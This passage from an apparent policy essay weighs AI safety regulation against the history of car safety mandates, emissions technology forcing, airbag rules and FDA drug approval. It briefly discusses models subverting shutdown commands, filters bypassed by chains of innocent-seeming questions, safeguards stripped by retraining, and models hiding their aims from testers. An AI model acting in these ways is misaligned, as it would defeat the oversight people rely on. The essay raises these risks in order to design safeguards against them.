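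NHTSA tested reflective tape for lorry trailers on the road in much the same way. Drivers were hitting trailers at night because they could not see them, and red-and-white tape made the trailers visible. In the trial, the tape reduced side and rear impacts by 21 per cent in the dark and 16 per cent in daylight. NHTSA could see why tape would help at night but was less sure about the daytime, so it counted only the night-time benefit when it wrote the rule. That caution was justified, because the tape had no significant effect by day once it was compulsory. At night it cut impacts by 29 per cent, more than NHTSA had predicted.

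### Safeguards that an AI law could name

Mandates worked well where people understood how the harm happened and the device had already been shown to reduce it. The steering column and the tape met both conditions. The brake light had done well in three trials, but nobody had a sound explanation of why it worked. The scrubber rule suggests that understanding the device isn't enough either. Engineers understood scrubbers well, but the rule went wrong because it excluded a cheaper method and gave nobody a reason to do better than 90 per cent.

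Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Those requirements could include particular safeguards. Four obvious candidates are security for model weights, misuse filters, logging and a means of shutdown. They differ a good deal in how well people understand them and how quickly they would go out of date.

**Security for model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, without any of the controls that the developer runs around it. So it is clear how theft could cause harm, and some defences rest on facts that change slowly. For example, a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If the machines that hold them can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to extract them over the network, or nearly six if they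 are compressed to half the size, which gives the security team time to notice. A law could also require two people to approve any access to the weights. Banks have long used this precaution, and it would still make sense in ten years.

A list of approved security software, by contrast, might be out of date within months. It would also be hard to prove that all these measures together would stop a foreign intelligence service, since a successful theft may never be discovered. But weight security is the most like the steering column of the four, if the law names the durable measures and lets officials update the rest.

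**Misuse filters.** A filter checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Its effect on a single request is simple, but it is much less directly tied to preventing harm, since a series of harmless-looking questions can get past it. Attackers also study a filter in order to defeat it, unlike drivers, who stopped noticing the brake light without meaning to. Good results from a filter's first months may therefore be a poor guide to its second year. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can also leave the filter out.

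Popp's findings suggest that if a statute required a filter that blocks 90 per cent of a set of test requests, developers would have good reason to make such a filter cheaper and less annoying to customers, but little reason to reach 95 per cent. A better statute would require developers to have some filter and keep testing it against new attacks, though this would be mostly management-based regulation rather than a design mandate.

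**Logging.** A log records what users asked and what the model did. It does not prevent harm by itself, but it helps investigators reconstruct an incident and lets a developer notice that one account has asked forty questions about fermentation, each innocent on its own. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. A duty to keep logs should remain useful as models change, although more will be worth recording as models take more actions on other computers. The main objection is privacy, because logs expose what ordinary users have asked.

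An inspector can confirm that a firm keeps logs, but logs do no good if no one reads them, so a mandate would also have to require that someone does. For instance, it could require the firm to review suspicious accounts within a set time and to keep records long enough for an investigator to use them.

**A means of shutdown.** An operator can shut down ordinary software by stopping the program or cutting power to the machines. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and it could hardly have covered more. A developer can't shut down a stolen copy running elsewhere, so shutdown depends on keeping the model's weights secure.

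Whether a shutdown mechanism works may also depend on the model. The ban bill's list of dangerous abilities includes subverting shutdown commands, so its sponsors evidently don't assume that shutdown will always work. Requiring a power switch that the model cannot reach through any network is safer than requiring a command that the model has to obey, and the requirement should take longer to become outdated. People can be a weak point too. Once hospitals or banks rely on a model, the person at the switch will hesitate, and a switch that nobody has used may not work. A statute could require regular drills in which staff actually turn the system off, move its essential users to a substitute, and record how long it took.

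## Technology-forcing rules that require what does not yet exist

Developers can already secure a model's weights and filter misuse, though imperfectly. For some other dangers, nobody has a safeguard that a law could name, but a legislature can still set a deadline and leave industry to find one. The best-studied attempts come from the American car industry. Around 1970, the federal government required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions sharply and to provide devices that would protect people automatically in a crash. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, consider this close to an ideal natural experiment because the same companies faced both requirements and the results were very different.

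### A threat that industry has to believe

A regulator who requires only what firms can already do will get existing technology. To get anything better, she has to require more without knowing how much more is possible. The firms have a better idea of what is possible, but they have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since the regulator may require whatever they admit they can do.

Firms have to guess what will happen if they miss the deadline. Suppose a carmaker can meet it only if a $100 million research project succeeds, which has an even chance of happening, and that missing it would cost the company $1 billion if the government enforced the rule. The research would save an expected $500 million multiplied by the probability of enforcement, so the company should pay for it only if it puts that probability above 20 per cent.

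A harsher penalty may not help, because a government is less likely to impose one that would put thousands of people out of work. *Technology Forcing*, a 1990 law-journal commentary, argues that when regulators demand too much, firms can count on somebody changing the rules. Firms are safest if they all fail, because the government must then back down or close the industry. If one carmaker succeeds, the government can enforce the rule against the others and people can still buy cars.

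In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on emissions, which made it harder for them to coordinate delays. But Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* says the settlement also created an "information vacuum", so regulators had to work out for themselves what was technically possible.

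### Ninety per cent by 1975

Federal emission limits at first followed what carmakers could already achieve. At the end of 1970, Congress instead required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and set a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for a year later. The EPA translated the first two targets into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. Congress let the agency suspend these limits for one year, but only if carmakers had tried in good faith and could show that the technology was not available.

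Five manufacturers applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by companies that made catalysts and other control devices. Only one car had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. The agency refused the suspension anyway. It predicted that carmakers could comply by fitting a catalytic converter, whose precious-metal coating helps burn off pollutants in the exhaust.

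To make this prediction, the EPA took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for the change it expected by 50,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, it used an average factor of 0.80, meaning that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles with the EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 grams with the academy's and fail badly.

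The manufacturers sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges accepted that the agency could rely on a prediction but required it to show that its method was reliable. They also carefully considered the consequences of a wrong prediction. An EPA official had argued for erring on the strict side, because the agency could relax a limit that nobody could meet but could hardly restore one it had suspended.

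The judges saw "grave problems" with this. The EPA could stop the sale of every car that missed the limits, but they thought it would never do so while about one American job in seven depended on car production. They expected it to relax the rule at the last minute instead, which would put whichever company had done the most to comply at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors at the time. If Ford prepared its factories for the strict limit and the EPA then relaxed it to suit General Motors, Ford's cars would perform worse than its rival's.

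Waiting a year, on the other hand, seemed likely to do little harm. The 1974 cars already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars, and if drivers disliked the 1975 models enough to keep their old ones, refusing to wait might even increase pollution.

The EPA granted the suspension in April 1973 but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Most carmakers met these limits by fitting catalytic converters, which most new American cars had in the 1975 model year. The agency also had to make oil companies supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst.

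The original targets took much longer. Congress postponed them in 1974, and a year later the EPA granted another delay because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977 carmakers were preparing 1978 models that they could not lawfully sell. Congress then moved the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the carbon monoxide target to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Lee and colleagues record that Congress later required a further 60 per cent cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which brought the limit back to 0.4 grams, 18 years after the original date.

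Even so, this is one of the clearest successes of technology forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, credit the EPA with forcing carmakers to adopt the converter. The agency later estimated that the 90 per cent cuts cost an extra $746 a car. But Congress was building on earlier research. According to the Department of Transportation, the three-way converter, which deals with all three pollutants and became common in the early 1980s, had its origins in work by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s. The law made companies finish and install a device they had been in no hurry to use. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, quote an earlier paper in which Gerard and Lave warn that "it is not possible to force invention".

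That paper also suggests that General Motors and Ford invested heavily, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the act. Chrysler would have been right to expect delays, since the deadline moved four times, but the converter did eventually come into use.

### The long fight over passive restraints

A passive restraint, such as an airbag, protects people without their having to do anything. Regulators wanted one because so few Americans wore seat belts. In the early 1970s about 20 to 30 per cent used a lap belt, and at most 5 per cent used one with a shoulder strap. In July 1969 the government proposed requiring airbags in new cars by January 1972. By the time a court ruled on the carmakers' legal challenge, the government had postponed the deadline to August 1975.

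In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers argued that regulators could require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because regulators would then have to wait for carmakers to make every improvement voluntarily. Under the ruling, the government could make companies spend more on safety technology than they wanted to, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

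But the court struck down the test because the law required safety standards to be objective. The test measured the forces that a crash exerted on a dummy, but the specifications allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible and left too much open about its head and chest. Two dummies could both meet the specifications and give different results in the same crash.

NHTSA knew about the problem and called the dummy the "best available". It promised not to penalise a carmaker whose cars passed the company's own tests but failed the government's, if differences between the dummies explained the failure. The court considered this promise worthless because officials would still have to judge why the results differed. It held that a company could not be required to develop a restraint without a test that gave consistent results. NHTSA later told a senator that it had made the dummy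 its main focus because of the ruling.

Until 1975 carmakers could instead fit an interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts, and most did. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply. Congress also gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules. General Motors offered airbags on some models from 1974 to 1976 and ordered 100,000 sets of sensors, but according to Lee and colleagues it sold only 10,000.

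The requirement then changed with almost every transport secretary. William Coleman suspended it in 1976 because he expected the public to resist the devices, although he believed that they worked. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it a year later, with a phase-in from 1982. In 1981, with the car industry in trouble, the Reagan administration reopened the question and NHTSA dropped the rule. The agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but they were now planning to fit about 99 per cent with automatic belts, most of which owners could detach and leave off. NHTSA decided that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little.

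The Supreme Court sent that decision back in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). NHTSA still believed that airbags worked, so if detachable belts were a loophole, it could have closed it by requiring airbags, but it had not considered doing so. Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because such a belt keeps working until someone takes the trouble to detach it.

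A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year, after what the Justice Department's brief in *Geier v. American Honda* describes as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Congress did not require airbags until 1991, and all new cars had to have them by the 1998 model year.

Gerard and Lave argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the delay, and that airbags were no more complex or expensive to adopt than converters. As Lee and colleagues summarise their argument, the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own rules. That made NHTSA a much better target for lobbying. However, the limits on the EPA may also have encouraged Chrysler, because an agency's threats are easy to disbelieve when it has few options short of closing factories.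 Restricting a regulator's power to grant delays seems to help only if the legislature also refuses to grant them.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" and assume that a device was ready once a carmaker had sold it. They instead studied patents from 1968 to 1998, 2,108 for emission controls and 6,357 for safety. Patenting in both fields rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when regulators became less strict, and rose again in the 1990s. The evidence for emissions is mostly timing, so it cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of other events in the same years, such as the oil crises. But if the pattern does reflect regulation, both rules stimulated research, and only the emissions rule promptly got the results into most cars.

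### Children and small adults killed by airbags

Kahane estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 40,000 American lives by 2012. NHTSA also attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the victims were children, including babies in rear-facing seats, and many of the others were short adults who sat close to the steering wheel. More than 80 per cent of the victims wore no belt or wore it improperly.

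The government's crash test was partly to blame. It required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour. An unbelted man flies forward at once, so the bag has to be large and fill within a few hundredths of a second. If a child has slid towards the dashboard during braking, a bag like that hits the child with enormous force. The test could not reveal this danger because it used no child-sized dummy. Engineers had known about the danger for decades. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit noted that Eaton, an airbag supplier, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future".

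Carmakers said the unbelted test had forced them to use such powerful bags. Their critics replied that designers could still choose how to fold the bag, where to point it and how severe a crash had to be to trigger it, and that some models passed the same test with far fewer deaths. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, and carmakers reduced the power of their bags. Child deaths fell sharply, with no clear loss of protection for adults. Parents were also moving children to the back seat after public warnings, so the new bags don't explain the whole decline. The test was probably a major cause of the deaths, but it did not make them inevitable.

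Congress ordered a better rule in 1998. NHTSA restored a barrier test for unbelted occupants and added dummies representing women and children to the one representing an average man. It is hard to say how much harm the years of delay did. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, which now looks much too high for airbags alone. If every car had had a 1973 airbag when few children were properly belted in the back, the airbags might have killed many more children.

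### Truck brakes and electric cars

A federal standard that took effect in 1975 required heavy trucks to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels. In practice, manufacturers had to fit electronic antilock brakes, which were then fairly new, and many of them malfunctioned on the road. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the rule might have made the roads more dangerous than before. It suspended the antilock requirements until NHTSA had convincing evidence from vehicles in use. The agency required antilock brakes again in 1995, for trucks built from 1997, after the electronics had improved. Carmakers who missed an emissions deadline had left the air dirtier for longer, but the truck makers met their deadline by putting unreliable brakes on the road.

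California went further than either federal agency. In 1990 its air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to ensure that zero-emission vehicles made up 2 per cent of their sales in the state by 1998, rising to 10 per cent by 2003. In effect this meant battery cars, and no battery then available could give them the range most drivers wanted at a reasonable price. The state dropped the early targets in 1996. It later gave carmakers credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and rewrote the rule again after they sued.

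Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate "a good example of overreach" that led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. Lee and colleagues judge it more favorably, crediting it with encouraging hybrids and other very clean cars as well as electric ones. Later events make Hart's verdict look too harsh. The rule let companies trade credits, so a newcomer could make money by selling them to carmakers that fell behind. Tesla earned about $68 million from these sales in one quarter in early 2013, when it made its first profit, of about $11 million. By 2023, about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids.

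Still, such cars first passed 10 per cent of sales in 2021, 18 years after the original date. Much of the progress came from batteries that other firms had developed for laptops and phones, and from subsidies in several countries. The political risk also remained, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission California needed for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

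### Why some of the rules worked

The emissions rule had a target that everyone could measure. Carmakers and regulators disagreed about whether a 1975 car would meet the limit of 0.41 grams per mile, but they agreed on what the limit meant. The measure was far from perfect, as Volkswagen's defeat devices later showed, but it let the EPA set interim limits and gain most of the benefit while it waited for the rest. The first airbag rule lacked such a reliable measure because its results depended on the test dummy used.

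Suppliers also helped. Catalyst makers such as Engelhard stood to profit from a strict rule, so they had good reason to show the EPA what was possible. Their test cars gave the agency evidence that did not come from the companies it was regulating. Airbags had eager suppliers too, but they helped less because carmakers could choose easier options, the interlock or automatic belts.

The threat to close the industry was the weakest part of the emissions rule, and Congress backed down whenever a shutdown came close. The smaller penalty under the interim limits worked. A carmaker could stay in business by fitting a converter, so the government did not have to make a threat it would not carry out. In 1977 Congress created another fallback, this time for heavy trucks and their engines. A manufacturer that cannot meet a new limit may pay a penalty on each engine. The EPA sets the penalty high enough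 to remove the manufacturer's advantage over rivals that comply, which addresses the D.C. Circuit's worry about punishing the leader.

A modest penalty can also be a stronger incentive than a drastic one if the government is more likely to impose it. In the earlier example, if the carmaker sees only a 10 per cent chance that the government will impose the $1 billion loss, the research is worth $50 million to it, half what it costs. If the carmaker were instead certain to pay $300 million for missing the deadline, the research would be worth $150 million.

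The truck brakes show why regulators also need to know that a new device works on the road. The standard had a measurable target, suppliers were ready to meet it, and manufacturers took the penalty seriously enough to comply, so the unreliable brakes reached the road.

### Would strict conditions force AI safety research?

One argument for strict AI laws is that a rule of "no release until safety is shown" would push developers to invent better safety methods, as the Clean Air Act pushed carmakers to develop cleaner exhausts. Safety research now competes for staff and chips with work that makes a model more capable and easier to sell. If a developer could not release a model without evidence of safety, that evidence would be worth as much as the model. Developers would also have a reason to reveal what they knew about making models safe, unlike the carmakers, who had a reason to hide what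 they knew about reducing emissions.

The threat to block sales would also be more believable than it was in 1975. A carmaker that can't sell this year's cars has almost nothing to sell, whereas an AI developer that can't release its new model can keep selling the old one, and its customers lose an improvement rather than a service they rely on. The EPA official's argument for erring on the strict side would be stronger for AI. The D.C. Circuit rejected it partly because another year of slightly dirtier cars would do little harm, but a dangerous model that anyone can download may do a great deal of harm, and nobody can recall it once it is released.

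The main objection is that there is no agreed measure of safety for developers to meet. The closest parallel is the test dummy in the *Chrysler* case. Two competent assessors could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one spent a week trying to break its safeguards and the other spent three months. A developer that can't tell which result will count doesn't know what to research. It may do better to spend its money on lawyers, or on whatever evidence persuaded the regulator last time. If the regulator refuses every application because no evidence seems good enough, the rule becomes a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it. Developers would then take their case to Congress, as the carmakers did.

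A strict rule might also force people to develop the test for compliance. After the *Chrysler* ruling, NHTSA wrote much tighter specifications for its crash-test dummy, and General Motors had already suggested improvements. This supports the argument, but the airbag requirement had to wait in the meantime. Researchers could also check dummies against the injuries of real crash victims, whereas there is no such record of AI catastrophes to check a safety test against.

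So the argument is convincing for some safeguards and weak for others. It is convincing for the earlier example of a deadline for making the safeguards on downloadable models survive retraining. A regulator could give a skilled team a month and a fixed computing budget to retrain the model, then check whether it helps with a list of forbidden tasks. Researchers have proposed several ways to make safeguards last, and although others have broken many of them, a developer would know where to start. A developer that missed the deadline could still offer the model through its own servers, where users cannot retrain it freely or remove its safeguards.

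A law could require developers to prove that a model is not hiding its aims from its testers. No accepted measure exists for that, and developers have no proven technology to adopt, so a deadline would be an attempt to force invention. *Navigating implementation dilemmas in technology-forcing policies*, a University of Manchester study, describes two approaches that have succeeded. In one, the government sets targets early and adjusts them if it meets protests or technical problems. In the other, it starts flexibly and sets and enforces targets only once the technology has settled. The second approach suits hidden aims better, and the government could pay for research on measurement in the meantime. The risk is that developers may build a model that deceives its testers before anyone has agreed how to test for deception.

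## Approval before release and the drug model

Approval regulation keeps each new product off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, whereas a technology-forcing rule lets companies keep selling their existing products until the deadline. The best-known approval regulator is the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well its methods would suit frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already written a long history of the agency.

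They argue that approval regulation depends on combining compulsory tests with a veto. A company that needs the regulator's consent has good reason to run the tests properly and share the results. It also wants the regulator to trust it next time, since new drugs earn more than old ones. A regulator that could only require tests, or only refuse permission, would have much less influence over companies.

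The FDA gained its veto over new drugs in stages. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove bad ones, but only after they had gone on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, describes the 1937 poisoning that changed this. The S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

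The 1962 amendments to US drug law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. They gave the Food and Drug Administration 180 days to act on an application and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

### What a drug company has to show

A company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, and must then register it with the FDA before giving it to people. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 volunteers, most of them healthy, and test for basic toxicity and a tolerable dose. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials involve several hundred to a few thousand patients, and normally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, with patients assigned at random.

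The company submits the results in a long dossier, along with manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA scientists review it, sometimes with advice from outside experts, and the agency decides whether the company may sell the drug. The label states what the drug is for, who should take it, the dose and the known risks. After approval, the FDA can require more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

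Follow-up matters because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug fatally damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is about a 74 per cent chance that none will suffer this harm. If a million people then take it, about 100 will die. But follow-up is a weak part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

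The FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its harms, because the law does not define a safe drug through a general limit on toxicity or a list of acceptable molecules. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug does what its label claims. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the use and the patient. A drug that causes hair loss and weakens the immune system may be a good treatment for leukaemia but a terrible one for headaches. The FDA even approved thalidomide in 1998, for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

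So the lawmakers of 1962 needed to know what kind of experiment would show that a drug was safe, not which drugs were safe. They could rely on decades of work by doctors and statisticians on clinical trials. Approval regulation still leaves specification uncertainty, because it replaces the question of what a safe product looks like with the question of what would count as proof. That is an improvement only if someone can answer the second question.

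### When a trial measures the wrong result

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The FDA had approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that were very good at this, and doctors gave them to many heart-attack survivors. Some cardiologists thought it would be unethical to give such patients a placebo.

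The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so anyway. Its researchers first gave the drugs to each patient and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so by the usual measure the treatment had worked in everyone who took part. Debra Echt and her colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the two drugs died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

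Doctors had relied on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. This one, the number of extra heartbeats, improved even as the treatment harmed patients, so a larger trial that counted them would only have made doctors more confident in the wrong conclusion. The result also shows why approval has to be for a stated use, since doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

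Regulators still use surrogates because waiting to see whether patients live longer can take years. In some fields, according to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators now approve most or all new drugs based on measures such as tumour growth. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA went further and introduced *accelerated approval*, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. This served AIDS patients well, because many would have died waiting for longer trials and the blood tests that regulators relied on turned out to predict survival reasonably well.

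Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is a much less encouraging example. It clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22 per cent compared with a placebo, while the other showed no benefit. The FDA asked its outside advisers whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency had told them that it was not treating amyloid as a surrogate.

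In June 2021 the FDA gave Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid from the brain. Three of the agency's advisers resigned over the decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial. Amyloid clearance may have had some value as a surrogate for clinical benefit, since lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial. But the FDA turned to this surrogate only after the direct evidence had proved ambiguous, and a standard does little to constrain a regulator that can change the measure at that stage.

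CAST could expose a bad surrogate because deaths were common, with about one patient in 29 dying even in the placebo group. Nearly every test in an AI law would also be a surrogate, but it would stand in for catastrophes too rare to count in a trial. There may therefore be no equivalent of CAST to reveal a bad test.

### The costs of caution and haste

The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic attack on the 1962 amendments in 1973. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used trends from the earlier period to predict what would have happened without the amendments, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the new rules. He accepted that the rules had kept some useless drugs off the market, but calculated that patients had lost more than they gained. He put the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per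 cent tax on their medicines.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that drug research had become less productive in both the United States and Britain, where the rules were looser, but that the decline was larger in the United States. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of what patients lost, since the FDA eventually judged ineffective 1,051 of the 3,443 products it reviewed from before the amendments. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments delayed some good drugs, but his estimate of the loss is hard to trust.

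FDA officials have a reason to err towards delay. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and their families may testify to Congress. People who die because a good drug is late rarely know that it could have saved them. In 1992 Congress tried to reduce delays by letting the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines.

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug approved in those months for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times. The FDA had approved Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, just before a six-month deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a range from 1.3 to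 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the pattern again in a fuller study in 2012. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain some of the pattern. The rest of it suggests that reviewers under pressure approve drugs before they have settled their doubts.

Both problems would be worse for an AI regulator. A ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for an ordinary drug, could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. A much shorter review would leave little time to resolve anything unexpected.

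### Why an AI model is harder to approve

Every packet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so reports from thousands of patients all bear on the same product. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an AI regulator would have such a clearly defined product to approve. A developer can fine-tune a model after approval or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. If officials learn that one version is dangerous, they may not know how many others share the fault. They would also have to decide which changes create a new product. Requiring approval for every update would be unworkable, but developers could use a list of exempt changes to avoid review.

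Companies that build products on a model also affect how dangerous it is, since they may add or remove safeguards, yet they know far less about the model than its developer does. Drugs reach patients through doctors, who have professional training and can be sued for negligence. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses it wasn't approved for, which is the closest parallel in medicine to a general-purpose model, but no comparable profession mediates between an AI model and its users.

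Controlling sales is also not enough. A failed drug can be stored without harming anyone, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs and data centres.

Their deeper objection is that the harms of AI are harder to predict than those of drugs. Drug reviewers already know many of the things that can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have well-tested ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. With AI, people may be able to name a danger but not say how likely it is, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also not think of the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators applied to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 financial crisis, which did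 not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even a regulator with good tests would need people to enforce them. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclose much less. A company could also move to a country with weaker rules, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that they are hard to hide.

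Some of these objections also apply to the alternatives. A performance standard also needs a reliable test, and a ban has the same difficulty with foreign developers. Approval at least keeps a model off the market while its safety is in doubt, so the developer bears the consequences of the uncertainty. The objection that the product is ill-defined is more specific to approval, because a licence has to cover a defined product, and it is far from clear how to define one that changes every few weeks.

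Carpenter and Ezell think the problems could be solved. Drug regulation, they note, took most of a century to develop and began with lighter rules. Governments could start by making developers register models and report incidents, then use what they learn to standardise tests and decide whether a veto over releases would work. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American approach instead of leading the United States to weaken its own rules. An early regulator of AI might therefore set an example for others.

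This is sensible advice for harms a country can recover from. But Congress gave the FDA its main powers after the Massengill deaths and thalidomide, and nobody should plan to learn about AI catastrophes that way. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this difficulty, noting that the worst risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

### A licence modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, partly because it borrows mainly from aviation. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. An AI regulator would similarly work with the developer while the model was being made.

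A developer that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first apply for permission. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would grow, and show that the agreed security measures were in place. The regulator would monitor training and compare the model's abilities with the forecast at several checkpoints. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of what the developer had to demonstrate before release, with an experiment for each item. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. An approved model would come with a document, like a drug label, stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue.

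The proposal answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. Approval begins before there is a model to steal, and the certificate specifies the permitted uses. According to the proposal, few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator could get to know each company well. The checkpoints are the proposal's best idea, because they would give officials a record of how well developers predict their own models' abilities. If the forecasts kept turning out wrong, officials would have good reason to demand a wider margin of safety.

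The list of requirements is harder. *Certified Safe* lists five major challenges, two of which are specifying a complete list and finding reliable experiments for each item. The others are companies using models without permission (including internally), computing-power thresholds that cover the wrong models, and harm to American innovation. AI developers and their regulator would have very few standards to start from. An aircraft maker and the FAA also negotiate over new features, but they start from a large set of standards, many of which officials wrote after investigating crashes. If an AI developer and its regulator settle the list during training, the developer can see which requirements its model is likely to fail and argue against those.

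The aviation record is also a little less encouraging than it looked in 2024. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, but a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The figure also leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Flying is still very safe, but the FAA did not catch a fault in the MAX that Boeing understood better than the agency did.

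### Objections to licensing

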